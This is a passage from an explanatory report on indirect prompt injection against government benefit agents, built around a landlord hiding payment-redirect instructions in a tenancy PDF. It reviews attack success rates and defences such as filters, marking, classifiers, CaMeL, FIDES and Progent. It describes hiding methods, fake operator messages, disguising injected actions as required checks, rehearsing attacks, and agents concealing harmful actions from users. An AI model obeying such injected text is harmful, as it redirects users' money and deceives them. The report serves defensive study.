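Khodayari and colleagues estimated how common injections are using Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of its October 2025 collection, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The rest of their 15,387 cases came from two search services for internet-connected machines.

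Most of these were crude, and many were defensive. Of the full set, 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them produce garbage. Another 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to expose automated visitors. Some injections had more than one purpose. Only 13 tried to steal data, and the researchers do not list redirecting payments as a purpose.

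Eight in a million is a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and most other languages. It is also a poor guide to tenancy agreements, which landlords send privately and Common Crawl does not collect. Website owners mostly want to keep scrapers away, but someone who can redirect rent every month has a financial motive to write a better attack. The researchers also cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026.

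### How often the attacks work

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates for recent models range from below 0.1% to more than 50%, largely because the tests give attackers very different opportunities. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with cash prizes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that planted prepared attacks in the files and program output that agents encountered during computing tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 model, and includes tests run with the security company Gray Swan.

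| Test | Design | Attempts | Success rate | Adaptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 13 models summarise pages with real injections | 5,200 | 1.6% | No |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people attack 13 models | 271,588 | 0.5% to 8.5%, by model | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 19 models do 40 tasks among planted attacks | 26,220 | 19.6% on average | No |
| Anthropic, fixed set | Fable 5.1 faces 1,804 attacks from competitions | 7,124 | 0.1% | No, not to this model |
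| Anthropic, coding | A trained attack program tries 40 scenarios | 8,000 | 56.9% | Yes, to the scenarios |
| Anthropic, screen control | A trained attack program tries 14 scenarios | 2,800 | 0.07% | Yes, to the scenarios |
| Anthropic, web browser | Attacks written against an older model, in 110 settings | 1,100 | 2.6% | No, not to this model |

Anthropic's rows leave out its filters for prompt injection.

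The competition is the best evidence on human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute helped design the scenarios, and both it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the full data. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user. The harmful actions resembled the agent's ordinary work, much as entering the wrong account number resembles filling in a form. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Newer models have since replaced both.

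Unlike Ana's landlord, participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the measured success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. However, one family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so attackers don't always need to know which model a service uses.

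The INFUSE average of 19.6% may overstate the risk because the 19 models include several small or old ones, and each agent could run any command on its test machine. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't evidence of safety because a spending limit cut its runs short. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, only 102 of 456 worked again. The software around the model therefore greatly affects whether an attack succeeds, and a benefits agent with a few narrow tools should be harder to exploit than one with a command line.

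In INFUSE's attacked runs, GPT-5 followed the attacker 26.3% of the time and completed the user's task 94.3% of the time. It often treated the injected instruction as one more step in the job. For Ana, a correct rent figure and a complete form would therefore not show that the payment field was safe.

Anthropic's own results vary widely between tests. On the fixed set, Fable 5.1 followed malicious instructions in 0.1% of single attempts. In the coding test, Gray Swan's strongest attack program succeeded in 56.9%, and filters reduced that to 12.8%. But every successful attack in the coding test was against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a safety classifier flags a request as a possible cyber risk. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and never followed the attacker's instructions. A housing form should trigger that classifier less often than code does, though even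 in the screen-control test about a tenth of requests went to the older model. A government buyer needs results for every model that might answer, tested with the safety settings the buyer will use.

The risk also depends on how the agent acts. When attackers had 15 attempts on the fixed set, none succeeded where Fable 5.1 used defined tools, while 4.1% succeeded where it controlled a screen. Ana's government agent is closer to the first case because it fills in fields through tools, while a commercial assistant operating her browser is closer to the second.

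OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, another 2026 model family, show that indirect attacks are much harder to prevent than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol. Attacks hidden in material that an agent processes succeeded at average rates between 2.94% and 3.77% across the three versions. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in a live service.

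Fixed tests also go out of date. OpenAI has acknowledged that its latest models already score near the maximum on the commonly used ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the September results, after 670 attacks were added to the benchmark, the model's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%. In Anthropic's newer browser test, 2.1% of attempts succeeded without added safeguards and none succeeded with the company's full protections, which the attacks had not been designed to defeat.

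None of these researchers tested a live government assistant or described an attack on one. The absence of such attacks from their work is weak evidence that government assistants are safe. Many of these assistants still only answer questions, so attackers have little to gain from them, and a victim of a well-concealed attack would not know to report it.

### Why a low rate still matters

A rate of 0.1% would be excellent if attackers had one chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

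1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 200 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 7% | 63% | 99% |
| 3% | 37% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

The formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed because real attempts are not independent. Some tasks resist every attack, while others fail quickly. Fable 5.1's measured rate within 15 attempts was 1.0%, below the 1.5% in the table. VentureBeat reported a larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, when it controlled a screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, so the formula predicts 86% after ten attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6% after 200, which is still unsafe.

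Ana will probably upload her agreement only once, but her landlord can test versions of it before he sends her the file. Anyone entitled to open an account can start a claim, upload a document and see what the agent enters, so he can discard the versions that fail. The average success rate therefore no longer describes his chances with the version he sends. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already worked once, and on the Claude and GPT models at least half succeeded again on the same model.

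An attacker who poisons a letting agency's template agreement can target many claims at once. If 2,000 tenants upload the agreement and the attack works 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect to redirect two claims. If he has rehearsed the attack and it works half the time, he can expect to redirect 1,000, unless applicants or officials notice that the account is wrong.

An attacker who rehearses on the government service leaves traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and the failures may reveal him early. An agency could also look for accounts that upload many versions of one document and abandon each claim. But it would see none of this if the attacker practised elsewhere on the same commercial model and used the government service only after finding an attack that worked.

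## Model training and filters against malicious instructions

The service can use four defences against the landlord's hidden paragraph before the agent fills in Ana's form. It can clean the file, mark its text as untrusted, and run that text through a smaller model that looks for instructions. The main model may also have been trained to rank its operator's instructions above anything it reads. Each defence lowers the attack success rates in the previous section, but attackers who adapt to them have broken most of these defences in tests.

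### Cleaning the file

The most thorough way to clean a PDF is to rebuild it. Software draws each page as an image, optical character recognition (OCR) reads the words off the image, and the model receives only those words. White text on a white page, comments, switched-off layers and text beyond the edge of the page don't show in the image, so they don't reach the model.

Removing the hidden parts one by one is less reliable because there are so many ways to hide text in a PDF. Besides white, tiny and covered text, *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists transparent text, text clipped to nothing and fonts that draw blank shapes in place of letters. Programs also differ in what they extract from the same file. One common extraction tool, for example, skips switched-off layers that ChatGPT could read. The checking program may therefore miss hidden text that still reaches the model.

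Murray's tool searches a document's extracted text for passages that resemble typical injections, then checks whether they are visible on the page. It renders the part of the page where each passage should appear as an image, runs OCR on it, and counts any words missing from the image as hidden. The tool caught the hidden instruction in all 26 files Murray made to test different hiding methods, and its false-alarm rate was about 0.092%, or one document in 1,100. Murray measured that rate on conference papers, which are much cleaner than a tenancy agreement photographed on a phone. The default list of suspicious phrases is also short and mostly concerns reviews and job applications, so a sentence about a bank account might not match it.

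The service has to check a file for hidden instructions before reducing it to plain text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, generated 29,322 PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their best detector used both the file's structure and its text. It scored 0.960 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. PromptGuard, a widely used text classifier, missed many of the attacks when it received only the extracted text. A simple model based on word frequencies got a perfect score, but further checks showed it relied on accidental clues in how the researchers had made the files. The files were all computer-generated, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their detector would do as well on real ones.

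Cleaning does not remove instructions that a person can see. If the landlord puts his sentence in the ordinary small print, the visible and extracted versions match. Very faint text can also get through. Murray's OCR program could read almost-white letters that people miss, so he had to blur low-contrast areas. Rebuilding also introduces errors, since OCR may read 900 as 300 on a creased page.

### Marking untrusted content

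The cleaned text then goes into the model's input with labels around it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes one pair of tags for the user's commands, another for material returned by tools, and written rules for how the model should treat each. A method called Spotlighting can mark the borders of the document, put a special character between its words or encode the whole text. Another method, sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the document so that the model reads the request last.

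The landlord could type a closing tag into his document and then write instructions as if he were the operator. The service can prevent this by using new random tags for each document, but he could still write an instruction that sounds like a necessary step in the application.

Marking helps somewhat and has little downside. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, using the older model GPT-4o. Attacks worded as important notices succeeded 42.2% of the time with no defence, 32.1% with Spotlighting and 21.8% with sandwiching. Sandwiching also slightly raised the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed, from 81.4% to 82.5%.

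### Detecting and removing instructions

A classifier scores how likely the document's text is to contain an injection, and the service rejects anything that scores above a chosen threshold. In another of Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, PromptGuard cut the success rate from 38.6% to 0.1% for attacks that began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions. For attacks that simply stated the instruction, the rate fell only from 34.4% to 33.8%. The landlord's sentence about the account ending 7730 would be an attack of the second kind.

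Classifiers also interrupt legitimate work. With no attack present, PromptGuard reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 81.4% to 71.1%. DataSentinel, which checks whether a document distracts a model from repeating a secret code, reduced it to 36.6%.

DataFilter removes the suspicious text instead of rejecting the document. It is a small language model that receives the user's request and the untrusted text and returns a cleaned copy. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 examples from a public dataset, each consisting of a request *u* and some accompanying data *x*. They made poisoned copies by inserting a request from another example at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle of the data. For each poisoned copy, training minimised

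L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | u, x_poisoned)

where θ stands for the filter's adjustable parameters. The loss is high when the filter gives a low probability to the correct clean text. The training set also included unpoisoned examples, so the filter learned to copy innocent data unchanged.

The filter must see the user's request to tell which instructions are legitimate. An early version that ran without the request blocked every AgentDojo attack, but it deleted anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless ones. A tenancy agreement is full of instructions to the tenant, so that version could delete the clause Ana's application depends on, which requires her to pay 900 on the first of each month.

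Across three sets of tests, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to 2.2%, while the agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 1%. It added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a US cent per task. A benefits agency could put DataFilter in front of a commercial model without the supplier's help, but the agency should keep the original file for its records.

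### Comparing content with the agent's purpose

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper from November, describes checking a document against the job the agent was deployed to do, rather than against one request as DataFilter does. A language model reads the organisation's policies, a description of the agent's role and the agent's configuration, then writes an "Intent Profile" that sets out the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools, data limits and prohibited behaviour. Where the sources conflict, the organisation's policies take priority, followed by the role description and then the configuration. The agency builds one profile for each agent and has to rebuild it only if the rules or the configuration change.

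In one use, a model rewrites or blocks incoming content that does not fit the profile. Copty and colleagues tested this on 887 synthetic interactions involving 35 agents. They counted a success when the agent completed a legitimate request or fully refused an illegitimate one. The figures are percentages, and the overall figure averages the four types.

| Type of interaction | No protection | DataFilter | Intent Profile |
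|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 97 | 90 | 91 |
| Outside the agent's role | 49 | 67 | 85 |
| Deliberate misuse of the agent | 85 | 90 | 96 |
| Malicious | 44 | 66 | 66 |
| Overall | 69 | 78 | 85 |

The advantage over DataFilter comes from cases where people ask the agent to do things outside its job. The two methods tied on malicious content, including instructions hidden in documents. The evaluation also simulated the agents' behaviour and used another model to judge the results.

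The profile worked better for monitoring what an agent had already done. On more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs, a monitor using the profile ranked a successful attack above another run 94.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor. But at the test's threshold, about a quarter of the profile monitor's alarms were false, compared with about 4% for AlignmentCheck. Such a monitor could still help Ana if it ran before she submitted the claim.

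A general statement of purpose wouldn't protect the applicant's payment field, because a housing benefit agent is supposed to enter account numbers. The agent's profile would need a specific rule, such as accepting bank details only from the applicant. Ordinary software can then enforce that rule even when the model follows a malicious instruction.

### Training the model to rank instructions

The last defence is in the main model. In StruQ, published in 2024, the software puts the operator's instructions and the untrusted data into separate channels, and training teaches the model to obey only the instruction channel. SecAlign, which followed, trains the model on pairs of answers to a poisoned input, so that it becomes more likely to give the answer that does the user's task than the one that follows the injected instruction. A related method, instruction hierarchy, teaches the model several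 levels of priority for instructions.

A model trained to resist malicious instructions needs no extra checking step when Ana uploads her file. But Neelou and colleagues say that this training takes expensive computing power, that developers must repeat it as attacks change, and that organisations using someone else's model cannot do it themselves. A benefits agency that buys a commercial model therefore depends on its supplier for this defence and has to test the result.

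A model trained to resist malicious instructions still has to follow some of what it reads, so an attacker can disguise an instruction as part of the task or a message from the operator.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Most of the figures so far come from fixed attacks, which researchers did not adjust to the defence being tested. Adaptive attacks are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

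Their automated attacks worked as a loop. Software proposed an attack, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They broke most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the 12 deal with users who ask for harmful material. The rest target prompt injection, and the results for seven of them were:

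| Defence | Where it acts | Adaptive success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted content | Over 95% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text, with training to reduce false alarms | 71% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and compares the agent's actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |
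| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96%, up from 2% with fixed attacks |

One successful attack on sandwiching presented the malicious action as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the model treats the check as part of that request. The attacks on StruQ mostly imitated messages from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but they found that adding more detectors did not solve the problem.

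Wang, Chen and colleagues, who developed DataFilter, tested it against the same kind of automated attack. The attack succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, compared with 93% against the next-best filter and 100% with no defence. The developers said the attack assumes full knowledge of the system, which they called "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario". They reported that adaptive attacks they wrote by hand succeeded no more than 1% of the time.

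Ana's landlord would know less than this attacker. He could not see a classifier's score, and he would probably have less computing power. But the human participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition also had limited information, and together they succeeded in every scenario. Like them, the landlord could rehearse his attack, with only the completed form as feedback.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign did well on fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but when ordinary code checked the output,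 nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. Protecting these secrets is easier than solving Ana's problem, because the code can be given the exact secrets to look for.

*RAISED* (2026), which describes a newer training method, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. The paper also tested an adaptive attack, but in most configurations the attacking program never achieved a partial success it could learn from. The reported results exclude the adaptive-attack runs because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

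OpenAI has responded by training its models against attacks that adapt. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve against each other. OpenAI then used this attacker to train GPT-5.6, which it describes as highly robust to prompt injection. GPT-Red was trained less on images and on attacks spread over several turns. The limited training on images matters here because a scanned agreement may reach the model as an image.

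A November 2026 study from Google DeepMind gives the most recent measure of how far models have come. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set 16 cooperating agents to attack each model in 100 simulated scenarios. The agents shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, these were the shares of scenarios in which each model held out:

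| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

The best model, Argon, is much harder to attack than the models of a year earlier. It resisted every attack for 150 attempts when the attacker was one of three weaker Gemini models. But better models are also better attackers, and Argon was especially good at making the injected action look like something the user's task required.

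The researchers switched off Google's external filters for these tests, so a complete product should do better. They also asked only for harmless, unrelated actions. A model might refuse obvious theft more often, but the landlord's change would not look like theft.

Limiting how many documents one person can test is worthwhile, because Argon's resistance fell by 21 percentage points after the first 150 attempts. The choice of model also matters a great deal. A government can run Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, which are open-weight models, on its own servers to keep applicants' data there, but it would then probably need stronger protection around the model.

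### A framework for government chatbots

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes seven layers of protection for government chatbots and tests four of them in a simulation. The four layers match known attack patterns, compare the meaning of messages with hostile and official examples, track risk through the conversation and look for unusual behaviour. Across 1,436 scenarios, they detected 72.9% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.8% of innocent conversations. The false-alarm rate fell to 2.9% when the system flagged suspicious messages and blocked them only if there was further evidence.

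The 72.9% figure includes every attack that the system flagged or blocked, while the 2.9% figure includes only innocent conversations that it blocked. The system blocked 29.3% of attacks, which is the figure to compare with the 2.9%. It flagged another 43.6% of attacks for closer monitoring but let them continue.

Despite the low average, the system blocked 14% of the 150 innocent conversations about government services, the group closest to what a benefits chatbot would handle. These accounted for all the remaining false blocks. Patil had deliberately included security-related wording in 40% of these conversations, so real ones might cause fewer errors.

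Patil argues that several layers together should be much stronger than one, since an attack has to get past all of them. But the chances of failure multiply only if the layers fail independently, and here the protection depended mostly on one layer. The comparison of meanings caught 43.6% of the attacks when every other layer missed them, while no other layer was the only one to catch more than 1.1%.

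The results provide little evidence about attacks hidden in documents such as Ana's tenancy agreement, because no category tested malicious documents. Of the 716 attack scenarios, 516 were harmful requests, such as for help with hacking, taken from two standard collections and entered as a user's message. Most of the others were also attacks that a user types into the chat.

### What false alarms mean for applicants

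Even a filter that seems accurate can be wrong about nearly every document it flags, because malicious documents are rare. Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious files, misses 5 and flags 9,999 innocent ones. The share of flagged files that are malicious is

95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

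or about one in 106. If an official needs five minutes to check each flagged file, the work takes about 840 hours. The false-alarm rate affects the result far more than a small improvement in detection would.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent files flagged | Flagged files that are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 10% | 99,990 | 1 in 1,054 |

The assumed 95% detection rate is also too high if attackers test their attacks beforehand. A filter could then miss most of the serious attacks while still flagging the same 9,999 harmless files.

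These errors would probably affect some applicants more than others. Someone without a scanner may photograph an agreement in bad light. If the file also has a text layer from an earlier scan, OCR may miss words in that layer, and a comparison tool would treat them as hidden. A letter asking the tenant to disregard an earlier rent notice resembles a classic prompt injection. Handwritten changes, unusual templates and documents in less common languages may also cause errors. The published tests mostly use generated files, conference papers and standard collections of text, so an agency would have to measure its own error rates on the documents its applicants send.

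A flag should therefore keep the document away from the agent without stopping the application. The portal can ask Ana to type in the rent and send the original agreement to an official. It should keep her original application date, so that a false alarm doesn't cost her a month's benefit, and tell her only that the system could not read the file automatically. Letting flagged messages through under closer monitoring, as CivicShield does, would be risky here because the landlord's instruction would still reach the model.

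Agencies also have to decide how much checking is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers on prompt injection and tested eight defences. None combined strong protection, good performance on ordinary tasks and speed. Cleaning files and marking their text take few enough resources to use on every upload. A stricter classifier makes more sense for an agent that can change a payment account than for one that only explains letters.

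## Limiting what an agent can do after reading an untrusted document

If the landlord keeps testing hidden instructions, one will probably get past the filters and the model's training. A benefits agency should therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow his instructions, and ask what he could then change. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from this assumption and argues that once an agent has read untrusted content, the system around it must make it impossible for that content to trigger a consequential action.

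The agent's access token is not enough to limit what the agent can do after reading an untrusted document, because the token lets it fill in the payment field. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential does not establish "which specific actions are authorized".

### The combination that makes an injection dangerous

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the theft. But even if Ana's agent had no way to send data out, the landlord could still redirect her rent money.

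Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Ana's agent has all three, because it reads the landlord's file, opens her claim and writes to it. Her approval before submission would satisfy the rule, but it would be the only barrier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

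The rule also depends on how an agency counts the properties. A diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a summary of Meta's post, marks any two as "Safe". An agency might decide that an agent has no access to sensitive systems if it sees only one upload and one blank form, but that agent could still enter the account number ending 7730. The rule helps identify dangerous designs, but the agency still has to work out which values a document can influence.

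### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and other organizations describe six designs for limiting what an agent can do after it reads an untrusted document. They think it is unlikely that anyone can reliably guarantee the security of a general-purpose agent built on current language models. An agent with one defined job is easier to secure, because its developers can remove every ability the job doesn't need.

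| Design | How it works | What a hostile document can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, because the model never reads it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of actions before it reads anything untrusted | The values used in those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
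| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The reader's answers |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, and software runs it on the documents | The values the program takes from them |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes text, usually the user's message, once the model has acted on it | Whatever the model did before the deletion |

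The researchers recommend combining designs. A housing benefit service could fix the plan in advance, use a separate model to read documents, and track the source of every value.

### A reader without tools

The model that reads Ana's agreement is called a quarantined model. It would work like this:

1. The planning model has seen Ana's request and the operator's instructions, but not the agreement. It asks for four facts from the file: the monthly rent, the start and end dates, and the landlord's name.
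2. Ordinary software passes the agreement and these questions to the quarantined model, which has no tools and cannot see Ana's profile or conversation.
3. As the quarantined model writes its answer, the software rules out any token that would break the required format. This is called constrained decoding.
4. The software checks that the rent is a whole number from 1 to 10,000, that both dates are real and in order, and that the name has at most 40 letters and spaces.
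5. The software copies the values into the form. The planning model learns only that they have arrived.

The landlord's hidden paragraph can still cause the quarantined model to return wrong values, but it can change only these four. If the model returned 7730 as the rent, the software would enter a rent of 7,730 and would not change the payment account.

The format also limits how much information an attacker can pass on. A field with N permitted answers can carry log₂ N bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little for an instruction. The rent and a date within a 20-year window each carry about 13 bits. The name carries about 190, enough for "tenant asks to be paid by cheque". The planning model should therefore never read the name. It can refer to the name by a label, such as "landlord_name", and the software can fill in the text.

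The payment account needs a stricter rule. Ana enters the account ending 4821 on an ordinary page of the portal, outside the chat, and the portal confirms that the account is hers and saves it in her profile. The agent gets a tool that selects the verified account and doesn't accept an account number, so no wording in the agreement can make the tool enter 7730. The rule also protects Ana if the landlord emails her "updated payment details" and she pastes them into the chat, where the agent would otherwise treat them as her own instruction. To change the account, she has to return to the portal page and pass a new identity check.

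### Fixing the plan and tracking each value

A fixed plan prevents the agreement from adding steps, such as opening a web address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to email today's calendar to the user's boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message. In Ana's case, a fixed plan would guarantee that the agent fills in the payment field once, but not that it enters the right account.

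CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, deals with this by tracking where values come from. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program. For Ana, it might look like this:

```
agreement = read_upload("tenancy agreement")
rent = ask_reader("monthly rent", agreement, whole_number(1, 10000))
account = verified_account("Ana")
fill("rent", rent)
fill("payment account", account)
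```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. It records the source of each value and who may read it, and checks these records against the agency's policy before every tool call. The policy could require the value in the payment field to come from the verified profile. If the planning model wrote a faulty program that took the account number from the agreement, the interpreter would find the landlord's file among the number's sources and stop the program.

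Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare CaMeL with similar systems in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They cite AgentDojo results from CaMeL's developers, in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

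The CaMeL paper also shows two ways to leak information indirectly. For example, an attacker may be able to infer a private fact from whether the agent takes a particular step, even if the fact never leaves the system. This matters less if all the agent's actions stay inside the benefit system, where the landlord cannot see them.

### Labelling data as trusted or private

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a Microsoft team, attach labels to data in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. One label in their system, FIDES, marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything made from both kinds counts as untrusted. Another label lists who may read the data. When the software combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result:

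{Ana, agency, landlord} ∩ {Ana, agency} = {Ana, agency}

Here the first list belongs to the tenancy agreement and the second to Ana's bank details. If the agent drafted a letter using both, the software would block it from being sent to the landlord, even if his hidden text had caused the model to write it.

Strict labels can quickly stop an ordinary agent from doing its job, because once an untrusted document enters the model's input, everything the model produces counts as untrusted and the policy blocks any consequential action. FIDES puts untrusted values in variables that the planning model can use without reading, and a quarantined model answers questions about them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL uses the same separation to keep untrusted data out of the planner's input.

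Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks switched on, none succeeded against either. The checks provided the full protection, and the variables mainly helped the agent stay useful. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Banking | Office work | Slack messages | Travel |
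|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 98.8 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.5 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 73.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 52.5 | 59.0 | 47.6 | 41.0 |

FIDES did worse on travel partly because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were by design, because those tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file.

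The result of zero successful attacks also depended on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an agency has no list of future attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. A benefits agency should instead treat all data as untrusted unless it comes from a named official source.

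### Permission rules for each tool call

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), leaves the agent as it is and puts a checkpoint between it and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under stated conditions, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. For Ana's claim, the rules could allow the agent to:

- read files uploaded to this claim
- fill in the rent field with a number from 1 to 10,000
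- use the verified payment account

In Progent, a language model normally writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. A revision could itself follow a malicious instruction, so ordinary software compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. It accepts the change automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A is the set of tool calls that the rules allow. In other words, a revision can remove permissions freely, but adding one requires approval.

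Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, and the agent remained about as useful on both. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions asked for more permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

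*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a model to filter malicious instructions when it updates the rules, and might loosen them by mistake. The comparison of old and new rules answers much of this objection, unless someone approves the changes without reading them. A benefits agency can avoid the problem altogether because it knows which fields the form has. Its staff can write the rules once, test them and prevent the agent from changing them.

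Permission rules give less protection when an attacker changes a value inside a permitted action. Wang and colleagues call this parameter manipulation, and give the example of an agent taking a fraudulent account number from a document. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, Progent blocked nearly all attacks that switched the agent to a different tool, but was little better than having no defence when attackers altered values. Developers can only write a rule that fixes the correct value if they know it beforehand, so the agency could write one for Ana's verified account but not for her rent.

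### What a forged rent can still do

The hidden paragraph could make the quarantined model return a rent of 9,000 instead of 900. Every design described so far would accept this number, because it is in range and comes from the expected document, and the agent has permission to enter it. Lowering the limit would reject some real rents for large homes in expensive cities, and the landlord could still choose a false rent below the new limit, such as 1,900.

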